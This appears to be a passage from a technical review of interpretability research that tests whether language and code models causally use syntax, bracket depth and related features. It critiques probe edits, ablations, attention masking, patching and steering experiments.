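An eightfold increase can still be small if the continuation was very unlikely before the edit, and the researchers describe their effects as small in absolute terms. The edits may also have changed more than the parse, because they affected continuations that fit both trees or neither, in ways that were harder to interpret.

The no-stack probe predicted individual parsing steps best, but edits through it did not steer GPT-2. As with dropout, a probe's predictive accuracy was a poor guide to whether edits through it would have an effect.

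Eisape and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 learns "stack-like representations of syntax". Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, object that the probe assumes a specific mechanism that the model is unlikely to have. The objection seems right about the stack, because the parsing program keeps the stack and selects which two words the MLP probe compares. The probe only needs those words' hidden states to show whether they are linked. The edits are still evidence that GPT-2 uses some of this information, and Hanna and Mueller use the same type of probe to measure which parses a model represents.

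### Switching syntactic features on and off

For their main experiments, Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders to split the internal states of Pythia-70M, a small language model, into separate features, without assuming any parser. They then looked for features that affect how the model continues ambiguous fragments such as "After the politician signed the bill". A comma next would suggest that the politician signed the bill, while "was" would make the bill the subject of a new clause.

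Many of the important features in the later layers were syntactic. Some were active on subjects, others on objects or at the ends of clauses. Many of those in the early layers merely detected particular words, including "the", which should not favor either reading.

To favor the less likely reading, the researchers set the subject features at "bill" to 2 and the object features to 0, and switched on the end-of-clause features at "signed". This reversed the model's preference between the comma and "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

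The experiment is good evidence that these features can control the choice, but weaker evidence of how much they contribute in ordinary runs. A value of 2 is about five to seven times their average activation on the test sentences. The features the researchers identified also do not reproduce the model's normal preference on their own. Keeping only those features made the preference 3.5 times as strong for fragments of this type and a fifth as strong for another type.

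The features for both readings were usually active at once, and the parsing probe assigned both some probability. An edit towards one tree may therefore only strengthen a parse the model already represented.

The same model can use syntax for one task and hardly use it for another. Hanna and Mueller gave the larger Gemma-2-2B complete sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled" and asked whether the boy fed the chicken. Gemma answered 71 to 83% of the questions correctly. But the features that mattered for these answers had almost no overlap with those that mattered for predicting the next word, and changing the syntactic features barely affected the answers. So evidence that a code generator uses syntax to predict the next token would be only weak evidence that a classifier built on the same model uses it too.

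Studies of larger models have mostly measured how an intervention changes a probe's output, not the model's behavior. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) patched the main verb in questions like "What did she think he ate?" in 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Replacing "think" with a verb that takes another kind of clause changed the distances that a structural probe found between later words. In eight models, the distances for two pairs of words changed in opposite directions, as the researchers' theory predicts. The verb evidently affects how these models encode the rest of the clause, but Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' behavior depends on what the probe measured.

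### When an edit changes too much

An edit can change a model's output for the wrong reason, for instance by disturbing a second property along with the intended one. To measure this, Canby and colleagues edited BERT's last layer to change the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, then checked the result with separate probes. *Completeness* is high if these probes detect the new number, and *selectivity* is high if their prediction of another noun's number stays the same. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

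| Method | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient edits through a nonlinear probe (three versions) | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 |
| Linear counterfactual edit | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Linear erasure (two versions) | 0.30–0.33 | 0.78 |

Erasure may have scored low partly because the checking probes were never trained on hidden states without grammatical number. The low selectivity of gradient edits is a more direct concern for the syntax experiments, which used the same general approach. In layers 1 to 9, however, gradient edits gave the best balance of the two measures. The effects that Tucker and colleagues found in BERT extended over many middle layers and went in opposite directions for opposite trees, so unintended changes to other information are unlikely to explain them all.

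Edits can also open dormant pathways. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention often push hidden states outside the model's normal range, which can activate such pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted dormant pathways in four language models to test how often they mislead researchers. They ran *distributed alignment search*, which looks for a direction in the hidden states that produces a desired change in the output. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100% of the method's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways when these produced unusual activity in individual neurons.

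Liu and Chen found signs of such reliance in at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one restricted type of search on subject–verb agreement. The true shares could be higher, because their check often misses pathways in which every neuron stays within its usual range.

Editing through a syntax probe is less exposed to this problem in one respect. Liu and Chen train their search to change the output, so it can succeed through any pathway that does so. Tucker and colleagues choose their edits only to change the probe's reading. If the output then changes as expected, it is not because they selected the edits for that effect.

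Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) give up this advantage in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*. They argue that a probe may divide singular from plural differently than the model does, so they drop the probe and edit the hidden state to raise the score of "are" and lower that of "is". This gives good control over the output, but a change from "is" to "are" is then no evidence that the model uses grammatical number. One could run the test in reverse by editing for the output and checking whether a separate probe then recovers a different tree. Tucker and colleagues mention such edits as future work.

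### What a failed edit would mean for a code detector

If researchers edit the syntax tree encoded in a fine-tuned hallucination detector, its judgments may stay the same even though the probe recovers the original tree well before the edit and the new tree after it. Edits to the question-answering model in 2021 had this result. In that case, the detector may not use syntax, or the edit may have changed a copy of the tree that the detector doesn't use.

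Repeating the edit through dropout probes, at several rates and layers, would help distinguish the two explanations. If the detector's judgment then changed in the expected direction, the first result was a false negative. If it still didn't change, it would be more likely that the detector doesn't use syntax, though it could be using a form of syntax that even a dropout probe misses. Recording the detector's raw score as well as its probability would help reveal small effects, which are hard to see when the probability is near 0 or 1.

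Dropout probes need a control too, because they spread the edit over more of the hidden state, and a larger edit can do more damage. Comparing their edits with edits of the same size towards a different tree, one that should leave the judgment unchanged, would show how much of the effect is specific to the syntax in question.

### A program has only one parse

These experiments depend on sentences with two valid parse trees, which complete programs don't have. According to PEP 617, the proposal for Python's current parser, a string that parses has exactly one valid parse tree. Editing the model's parse to any other tree would therefore contradict the tokens.

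An experiment on arithmetic gives an idea of what such an edit might do. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) studied expressions such as "3 + 4 * 5 =" in LLaMA 3.2-3B. The right answer is 23, but working from left to right without regard to precedence gives 35. The researchers swapped individual components between the hidden states of "+" and "*", ranked them by how much each swap raised the score of the left-to-right answer, and then swapped the highest-ranked ones together. In several cases, this changed the model's top answer. Because they chose the components for their effect on that answer and report no random control, the result is only weak evidence that they had found the model's representation of precedence.

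Unfinished code is more promising, because what comes next can change the tree. Consider the prefix `(a + b`. If a closing bracket follows, `b` is an operand of the addition. If `* c` follows, `b` belongs to a multiplication inside the addition:

```
before ")"          before "* c"

BinOp: +            BinOp: +
├── a               ├── a
└── b               └── BinOp: *
                        ├── b
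                        └── c
```

The distance between `a` and `b` is 2 in the first tree and 3 in the second. One could edit a generator's hidden states until a distance probe reads 3 instead of 2, then check whether `*` becomes more likely and `)` less likely.

AST-Probe would not work for this edit, because the node labels and order of heights it predicts for `(`, `a`, `+` and `b` are the same in both trees. The trees differ only in how `b` relates to a token that doesn't exist yet. AST-Probe could distinguish the possible trees for `(price`, where the label depends on what comes next.

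Tools for generating code could supply the alternative trees. *SynCode* (2024) tracks the parser's state as a language model adds tokens, so researchers could extend a prefix in two ways and compare the results. An extension can even change how the prefix divides into lexical tokens. In Python, `""` is a complete empty string, but adding a third quotation mark makes it the start of a triple-quoted string. *Structural Language Models of Code* (2019) represents an unfinished tree by the paths from its existing leaves to the place where the next node will go. These paths would give a probe a target that doesn't depend on later code.

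A harder problem is that knowing the alternative tree is nearly the same as knowing the next token. A probe trained to tell whether `b` will belong to a multiplication may only detect the model's prediction of `*`. Editing that prediction would make `*` more likely whether or not the model represents a tree.

Researchers could avoid this problem by training the probe only on prefixes followed by `)` or `*`, and then testing other tokens. A dot or an opening square bracket after `b` would also attach to `b` first, as in `b.price` or `b[0]`, whereas `-` would apply to the whole sum. If an edit towards the deeper tree made the dot and the bracket more likely but not the minus sign, it would have changed something more general than a guess about one token. The prefixes would have to allow all of these continuations, and researchers would need to account for how common each one is.

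Prefixes don't help with a detector that reads finished programs. The closest substitute is a pair of programs such as `price + tax * 2` and `(price + tax) * 2`, of which only one is correct for the task. Researchers could edit the first program's hidden states towards the second's tree and check whether the detector's judgment moves towards its judgment of the second. But the first program still has no brackets, so later layers could rebuild the original tree from its tokens. Researchers might therefore have to repeat the edit at every layer, as in concept scrubbing.

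## Bracket matching: a task where the true mechanism can be checked

In a string of balanced brackets, every closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. A short program can compute all the information a model needs for this task, so researchers can compare that information with what they recover using a probe. Real code is harder to study this way because nobody knows in advance which parts of the syntax tree a model needs for a particular prediction.

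### Three quantities in one string

A model that reads `([{}])` from left to right could keep track of three quantities:

- *nesting depth*, the number of brackets that are open;
- *tree distance*, the number of edges between two brackets in the string's syntax tree;
- the *current opener*, the most recent opening bracket that is still open, which the model has to close next.

In the tree, each matched pair has a node. Its children are the two brackets and any pair directly inside them:

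```
pair
├── (
├── pair
│   ├── [
│   ├── pair
│   │   ├── {
│   │   └── }
│   └── ]
└── )
```

| Bracket just read | `(` | `[` | `{` | `}` | `]` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree distance from the first bracket | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Current opener | `(` | `[` | `{` | `[` | `(` | none |

Only the current opener determines which closing bracket is legal. The depth is 2 after both `([` and `[(`, but the first needs `]` and the second needs `)`. Depth can still help a model find the current opener, which is always the latest opening bracket at the current depth. After `([{}`, for example, the depth is 2, and the latest opening bracket at that depth is `[`.

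### Removing depth and distance

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. The base models learned strings with 20 types of brackets, nested up to 10 levels deep. They chose the right closing bracket 98.2 to 100% of the time when the opening bracket was at least 10 positions back. In four harder variants, with up to 40 types and 18 levels, the models were right more than 99.8% of the time.

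In a base model, linear probes decoded the three quantities to very different degrees. They identified the type of the current opener perfectly, and their depth predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Distance was barely decodable, with a correlation of only 0.35 and squared errors larger than those from always guessing the average.

The researchers then removed the probes' directions from the hidden states. Removing depth did not reduce accuracy in the harder variants. They compare this result with the correlation of 0.67 from the base model, but the contrast is sharper within the harder variants, where the probe accounted for 71 to 89% of the variation in depth.

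Removing distance from a base model with 64-dimensional hidden states also did little at first:

| Dimensions removed | Accuracy lost, distance subspace | Accuracy lost, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

The distance subspace evidently affects the output less than an arbitrary subspace of the same size. For 32 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.458, as large as the loss, so some runs probably lost nearly everything and others almost nothing.

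### Masking attention to the opener

Attention masking tests whether a model needs information to move from one token to another. An attention head gives every available token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aₛ = exp(scoreₛ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

The head then adds up vectors from these tokens, each multiplied by its token's weight. Setting one token's score to −∞ makes its weight 0, so the head can no longer copy anything from it. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* distinguishes this intervention from methods that test where information is stored.

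When the bracket models have to close a bracket, their second layer (layer 1, counting from 0) gives about 98% of its attention to the current opener. In the harder variants, masking this connection lowered accuracy by 0.967 on average, while masking a random connection lowered it by 0.014.

The random connection is a weak control. Masking a connection also redistributes its attention to the other tokens, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) points out. If the opener has a weight of 0.98 and another token has 0.01, masking the opener raises the other token's weight to 0.5. Masking a random token with almost no weight barely changes the other weights. A fairer control would mask a connection that carries a lot of attention but should be irrelevant to the answer.

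The accuracy that remains is better evidence that the loss is specific. Subtracting the reported losses from the original accuracies gives:

| Bracket types, maximum depth | Accuracy before masking | Accuracy after masking | Guessing among the types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 18 | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| 30, 14 | 99.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 40, 10 | 99.9% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 40, 18 | 99.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

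The models do about as well as randomly guessing the bracket type, as expected if masking removed their access to the opening bracket's type.

Activation patching supports the same explanation. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket. They then copied hidden states from the original run into the altered one, only at the position where the model predicts the closing bracket. Copying the state from just after layer 1's attention step corrected all of the errors, while copying it from just before that step corrected none.

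As the researchers note, the score after the attention step is perfect by construction, because the rest of the computation depends only on the copied state. The informative result is the score of zero before that step, which shows that the opener's type had not yet reached this position in a form the model could use, so layer 1's attention must have brought it there.

### Does depth help to find the opener?

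Sharma and colleagues conclude that depth and distance are decodable but not causally necessary. However, they trained their probes on the hidden states after the final layer, and they seem to have removed the directions there too. Only the output layer runs after that point, and it doesn't need depth because the hidden state already contains the opener's type. The model could still have used depth in earlier layers to determine which tokens it attends to.

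From another experiment, the researchers conclude that the attention mechanism likely does use the geometry that the probes decode. An attention score comes from comparing two vectors, a *query* computed from the current token's hidden state and a *key* computed from an earlier token's. If both vectors encoded depth, the comparison could select openers at the current depth. When the researchers removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, attention to the correct opener fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32.

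This experiment has no reported random control, and it especially needs one because random subspaces did so much damage in the hidden states. Even so, the result makes "never used" too strong a conclusion. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the final prediction doesn't need these directions once attention has found the opener.

Even the narrower claim depends on how well the removal worked. Sharma and colleagues also removed a probe's direction for the opener's type, and this did far less damage than masking. The output layer receives only the final hidden state, so the type must be there for the model to choose the right bracket. The removal must therefore have left most of that information in place, though they take the result to mean that the model uses the type in its attention pattern rather than in the hidden states. Information about depth could also have survived its removal.

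Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that such a small effect can be misleading. On two tasks, tracking the parity of a string of bits and composing permutations, removing a single probe direction reduced the above-chance accuracy of several kinds of small models by at most 4.9%. Jiang then used iterative projection, stopping when a new probe did no better than chance or when 100 of the 128 dimensions had been removed. This reduced above-chance accuracy by 78 to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and model, even though in some of them a new probe could still recover much of the information. Removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. Jiang therefore recommends training a new probe after every removal, which Sharma and colleagues don't report doing.

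### Tasks that require depth

Other bracket tasks require depth. Jiang trained a four-layer transformer to output the depth at every position. Removing 32 dimensions eliminated 83% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for random dimensions. Because the model was trained to output depth, this result confirms that the method can detect use, but it provides little evidence about models that merely happen to encode depth.

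In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) used strings in which different types of brackets may overlap, so `([)]` is legal. A model then needs a separate count for each type, because a closing bracket is legal whenever the count for its type is above zero. When Singh removed one direction of a depth probe from the final hidden states, the share of strings the model handled without any error fell to almost zero. Removing random directions had no effect. This measure is strict, since a model that is right at 95% of positions would get only about 8% of 50-token strings entirely right. Still, the output layer uses the direction, probably because the task requires a count rather than the type of the last opening bracket.

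A model can also use a quantity that only resembles nesting depth. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python while forcing most of their weights to zero, which leaves few connections to trace. In one task, a model must close a list with `]` or `]]`. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head makes `]]` more likely if the average is high enough.

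This explanation predicts that the model will treat a long nested list as flat. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05. In tests, the model did wrongly choose `]` for long nested lists, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. The model therefore relies on the density of opening brackets, which usually correlates with depth. A probe trained on short lists could easily detect density instead of depth.

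### One connection in a sentence

Sharma and colleagues repeated part of their study with subject–verb agreement. They trained the same kind of transformer on artificial sentences with one subject and up to three distracting phrases, such as "by the cabinets". In 99.2 to 99.4% of cases, the model chose a verb form that matched the subject.

In three of four training runs, masking the connection from the subject to the verb in layer 1 reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, some of the information traveled through layer 0, so the researchers had to mask it in both layers. Larger models have many more of these alternative paths. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* masked connections across nine neighboring layers at once in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

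The replication provides stronger evidence that attention matters than that decodable information goes unused. A probe recovered whether the subject was singular or plural with at least 99% accuracy, but the task requires that information. Another probe predicted how many distracting phrases the sentence contained, which the task doesn't require, but the paper reports no attempt to remove that information and test whether the model uses it.

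The mechanism isn't universal even for brackets. One of the bracket models found the opener in layer 0 instead of layer 1. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) also trained transformers with two layers and one head on strings with two types of brackets. All were at least 97% accurate, but most didn't focus their attention on the current opener.

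Wen and colleagues also proved that a transformer can solve the task while paying equal attention to every token. The contributions of matched brackets cancel out, leaving only those of the brackets still open. Such a model's attention pattern would reveal nothing about its method, but masking the current opener should still cause errors because the total would lack that bracket's contribution.

### Information that is used but hard to decode

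*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied counting in images and found the opposite mismatch as well, hidden states that affect the answer although a probe can barely read the count from them. Huang and Chang fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to 10 simple shapes. The model divides an image into square patches, which it processes like tokens, and reads its answer from an extra token called CLS.

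In one experiment, the first image contained a square and a rectangle, and the second contained only the same square in the same place. The researchers copied the square's hidden state from the first image into the model's run on the second. Doing this in the middle layers changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though the square was the same in both images.

Linear probes could read the count only poorly from these tokens in the middle layers. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate, but copying the tokens no longer changed the answer. Copying them after the last layer can't change it, because the answer depends only on CLS. Probes could read the count from the CLS token in the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers, perhaps because attention was still adding information to it until then.

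The middle-layer tokens may be hard to decode because they don't contain the exact count. Copying a rectangle's hidden state from an image with three shapes into an image with only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2, never to 3. The state may encode something like "there are other shapes", which a probe for the exact count would largely miss. The probes also had only about 750 training images for 10 possible answers, so more data might have improved their accuracy.

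Huang and Chang studied a single trained model and 20 pairs of images. The mismatch doesn't appear in every model. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) intervened on a model that counts black stones in images, and concluded that the features its probes found do drive the count.

### From brackets to code

The distinction between using a tree to find a token and using it to produce the output should carry over to code. A code model might use syntax to find the start of a loop, copy the relevant information from there and then stop using the tree. An experiment that erased the syntactic subspace after that step would not detect this use.

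The single decisive connection may not carry over to other tasks or larger models. Closing a bracket requires one fact from one earlier token, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that tasks like this may favor such a mechanism. Their largest model has about 138,000 parameters. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) found that in language models with up to 7 billion parameters, many components of varying reliability contribute to closing parentheses.

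Brackets are also only a small part of a program's syntax. The tree for `price + tax * 2` depends on operator precedence, and Python marks the body of a loop by indentation. Even counting brackets is harder in real code, because a bracket inside a string, as in `print("(")`, doesn't need closing. Jiang's test on Python functions counted such brackets as part of the nesting, so it measured something slightly different from syntax.

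Hallucination detectors that take their answer from a special first token are a closer parallel to the counting model. After the last layer, the hidden states of the code tokens can no longer affect that answer, so decoding even a perfect syntax tree from them would show only that the detector encodes syntax.

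## Interventions inside code models

Researchers have altered hidden states and components inside code models and observed how the output changed. Most of these experiments concern properties other than the syntax tree, such as which programming language the model writes in or whether its program passes the tests. The experiments on closing brackets are the most closely related to syntax trees.

### Python or another language

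Code models usually write Python when a prompt doesn't name a language. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, asked whether a small group of components produces this preference. They use "syntax" to mean the choice of programming language, as shown by tokens such as `def` in Python and `fn` in Rust, and did not study parse trees.

They tested five base models with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned version of each, with Rust, C# and PHP as alternatives to Python. Each of the main prompts shows a short function under a language tag and then repeats the tag, so that the model has to start a new function in that language. The score is

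Δ = P(tokens typical of the other language) − P(tokens typical of Python)

Suppose that after a Rust tag, a model gives Rust tokens a probability of 0.80 and Python tokens 0.03. After a Python tag, it gives Rust tokens 0.01 and Python tokens 0.75. Subtracting the Python probability from the Rust probability gives scores of 0.77 and −0.74. The difference between the two scores, called the *separation*, is 1.51.

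The search for a circuit has four steps, in which a component is one attention head or one MLP block:

1. Replace each component's output with its average over the prompts, and keep the 12 or 40 components whose replacement lowers the score most on the other language's prompts.
2. Copy each of these components' outputs from a run on the other language's prompt into a run on the Python prompt, and rank them by how far they move the score.
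3. Add components in this order until they account for 90% of the full set's effect. These components are the circuit.
4. Compare the circuit with 30 random sets of the same size, correcting for the number of tests.

Together, the models, languages, prompts and limits make 55 settings:

| Prompts and models | Components allowed | Average separation | Circuits that beat random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
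| Constructed prompts, base models | 12 | about 1.6 | 1 of 15 |
| Constructed prompts, base models | 40 | about 1.6 | 6 of 15 |
| Constructed prompts, instruction-tuned models | 12 | about 1.8 | 2 of 15 |
| Natural code, base models | 12 | about 0.01 or less | 0 of 10 |

The models may still have a preference on natural code despite the near-zero separation, because the score is read wherever the code sample ends, and the next token there is rarely a keyword that identifies the language. The separation of 1.6 is also a poor measure of preference, because it mainly shows that the models follow the tag. With no tag, the base models leaned towards Python in 12 of 15 settings, by 0.01 to 0.39.

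Kumar and colleagues conclude that whether the preference looks localized depends on how many components the search may keep. The result of the significance test does depend on this limit, but four of the six circuits found with the larger limit hardly affect the model. Each moves the score by less than 0.07, and the score would have to rise by about 0.7 to 0.9 to favor the other language. The C# circuit in DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B moves the score by 0.61 but contains 39 of the 40 components allowed. Only the PHP circuit in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is both small and strong, with four components and a shift of 1.25.

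The random sets may also be too weak a control. The circuits consist mostly of MLP blocks, but CodeLlama-7B, for example, has 1,024 attention heads and only 32 MLP blocks. If the random sets were drawn evenly from all components, they would consist almost entirely of attention heads. A fairer control would match the circuits in both the number and the type of components.

The interventions sometimes changed the output. Copying a circuit's activity into a Python prompt made the model favor the other language in 2 of 45 settings. *Steering*, which adds the average difference between the two languages to the components' outputs, changed the most likely next token to the other language in 9 of 45. But strong steering often did damage. In Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, it inserted 126 pieces of C# into answers to unrelated prompts, where no C# belonged.

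Some circuits had a significant effect in the wrong direction, making Python more likely. In all these cases, the search had found no small circuit and returned every candidate. The researchers suspect that the copied late-layer outputs didn't fit the Python prompt and disrupted the model, so the effect is weak evidence of how the model normally chooses a language.

### A comment that contradicts the code

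Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, studied what models do when a name or comment contradicts the code. They wrote 45 short Python functions in three versions: one consistent, one with a misleading name or comment, and one with altered code. For example, changing "even" to "odd" in a comment creates a conflict without changing what the function does.

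Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had to predict each function's output. Only one of them, CodeLlama-7B-Python, was a specialized code model. Misleading names or comments lowered accuracy by 39.7 percentage points on average, and many of the wrong answers matched what the name or comment suggested. The researchers kept only names and comments that misled at least one of the four models, so the average overstates how much a typical conflict would lower accuracy.

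They then patched one token's hidden state at a time, at one layer, from one version into the other. If m is the model's score for one answer minus its score for the other, the effect of a patch is

recovery = (m after patching − m before) / (m in the other version − m before)

If m is −2 in one version and 2 in the other, a patch that raises it from −2 to 0 has a recovery of 0.5.

| Patched token | Typical layer of the strongest effect | Median recovery |
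|---|---|---|
| The changed word or number | 2 | 1.01 |
| Selected tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last token of the prompt | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The first and last rows are roughly what one would expect from any model, because copying the changed word's state in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word, and copying the last token's state in a late layer is almost the same as copying the answer. The middle row is more informative. In one function, the effect of changing "even" to "odd" appeared at the `0` in the code's test for even numbers, so information from the comment had reached the code it described. But the researchers counted only tokens with a recovery of at least 0.3, which partly explains the median of 0.52.

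Abdelsalam and colleagues changed the models' preference between two answers rather than only predicting it. They found similar patterns when patching in either direction. Patching in hidden states from an unrelated function would be a useful further control, because it would show how much any foreign hidden state disturbs the answer. The experiment tests how models combine comments with code, not whether they use the code's syntax tree.

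### Features linked to correct code

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about predicting whether code is correct. It builds an *attribution graph* for each line written by Gemma-2-2B, a general-purpose model. The graph's nodes include sparse features that approximate the model's MLP layers, and its edges estimate how much one node contributes to another. A classifier then uses summary statistics, such as the number of active features and the graph's density, to predict whether the line is correct.

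The classifier's AUC was 0.80 for Python, 0.68 for Java and 0.72 for C++. The alternatives, most of them based on the model's output probabilities, scored between 0.43 and 0.59. When He and colleagues trained the classifier on one language and tested it on another, its AUC fell to between 0.53 and 0.62, which only weakly supports their claim that errors have a universal structure.

A line's position in the program may explain part of the classifier's success. GPT-4o labeled the lines and was told to mark the first line that violated the task, and every line after it, as wrong, so later lines are more likely to be labeled wrong. A graph also tends to contain more active features when more text precedes the line, so the classifier could estimate the line's position from the graph. A baseline that uses only the line number would show how much position matters.

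*CodeCircuit* gives only one example in which an intervention changed the generated code. In a binary search, the model had written `high = mid` instead of the correct `high = mid - 1`. Setting one feature to zero during generation made the model write the correct line. The paper doesn't report a success rate for such repairs or the effect of switching off other features. Without these results, one example can't show that the feature caused the mistake, because many other small disturbances might also have led the model to write the correct line.

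In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) intervened more systematically on the base version of Gemma-2-2B. They looked for features that were active more often before the model wrote a correct program than before it wrote an incorrect one. Adding the direction of one such feature to the hidden states fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. The unmodified model solves 29.9% of the problems, so on 1,000 problems this intervention would fix about 28 programs and break about 44.

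They also removed the direction from every weight matrix that writes to the hidden states, so that no layer could add anything along it. The model then failed 83.6% of the problems it had solved before, compared with 19.0% when they removed a control feature instead. The failed answers were comments or empty text. The direction therefore seems necessary for the model to start writing code at all, but this doesn't show that it separates correct code from incorrect code. The experiment also used only one control feature, which came from layer 1, whereas the tested feature came from layer 16.

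Tahimic and Cheng describe another feature as a reliable detector of incorrect code, with an F1 of 0.821. Flagging every program as incorrect would also give an F1 of about 0.82, because about 70% of the model's programs were incorrect.

### Steering type predictions

*Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2024) tests two sizes of the code model StarCoderBase on filling in missing type annotations, such as `str` for the argument of a function that reverses text. The researchers took real programs for which a model gave the right type. They then made edits that left the right answer unchanged, renaming variables or types or deleting other annotations, until the model gave a wrong type.

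The steering vector is the average difference between the last token's hidden states before and after the edits. Lucchetti and Guha added it to the hidden states for other edited programs. The table gives the share of wrong predictions that steering corrected in the smaller model on Python:

| Edit | Steering vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming types | 90% | 10% |
| Deleting annotations | 48% | 20% |
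| Renaming variables | 24% | 17% |
| All edits combined | 36% | 16% |

The steering vector clearly outperforms a random one on renamed types, but only slightly on renamed variables. Even random vectors corrected some predictions, because the test included only prompts that the model got wrong. For the same reason, the test can't measure how many correct predictions steering would spoil.

Vectors computed from TypeScript corrected 85% of the errors caused by renamed types in Python. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the vectors activate a general mechanism for predicting types. The vectors might instead steer the model away from the unfamiliar names that the edits introduce in both languages. Either way, renaming doesn't change the shape of the syntax tree, so the strongest result is little evidence about whether the model uses that tree.

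### Training a probe on false rules

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) call their main test an intervention, but they changed only the probe's training targets, not the model's hidden states or output. The experiment is still useful because it separates what the model has computed from what the probe learns.

Jin and Rinard trained a transformer on programs that move a robot around a grid. Probes then used the model's hidden states to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. A probe might succeed by reading a list of commands from the hidden states and working out their effect itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the commands' meanings, for instance making `turnRight` move the robot forward, and recalculated where the robot would go. They trained new probes to predict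 the new results from the old hidden states. If the hidden states contained only a list of commands, the false rules should have been about as easy to learn as the real ones.

| Probe | Real rules | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes did better with the real rules, so the model had apparently tracked the robot to some extent. The gap was smallest for the strongest probe, as expected if that probe can learn more of the rules by itself. These results don't show that the model uses the robot's position to choose its next command.

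One could apply the same idea to AST-Probe by relabeling its training programs according to a false grammar in which `+` binds more tightly than `*`. The expression `price + tax * 2` would then get the tree of `(price + tax) * 2`. If a new probe recovered the false trees as accurately as the real ones, AST-Probe's success on precedence would be weak evidence that the model itself had worked out precedence.

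### Brackets in pretrained models

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied Pythia-1B, a general language model whose training data included source code. They gave it strings of up to four types of brackets and checked whether it predicted the right closing bracket.

To solve this task, a program would keep a *stack*, a list of the brackets still open. After `([{}`, the stack contains `(` and `[`. The pairs they open enclose the current position in the syntax tree, so the stack is part of the tree.

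Ji and colleagues identified a 24-dimensional subspace that encodes the stack and removed it from the outputs of the components that write to it. On new strings, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. When they removed random subspaces of the same size, accuracy stayed between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that Pythia uses information about open brackets, at least on artificial strings. But the stack includes the bracket that the model has to close next, and any solution to the task needs that information. Removing only the information about brackets further down the stack would test whether the model uses those too.

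In the same work, a linear probe explained 86% of the variation in nesting depth before Pythia had any training, so a probe's success does not by itself show that a model learned the feature. By contrast, the share of variation explained for the distance to the last open bracket rose from 3% to 68% during training.

Rai and colleagues used more code-like prompts, such as `print(str(str(123`, which the model has to complete with a single token containing three closing parentheses. They amplified the attention heads that had most reliably favored the right token on training examples. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying ten heads raised accuracy on prompts that need three or four closing parentheses from 0% to about 100%. In CodeLlama-7B, amplifying 20 heads hardly changed the score on HumanEval's programming tasks (from 30.5% to 29.9%).

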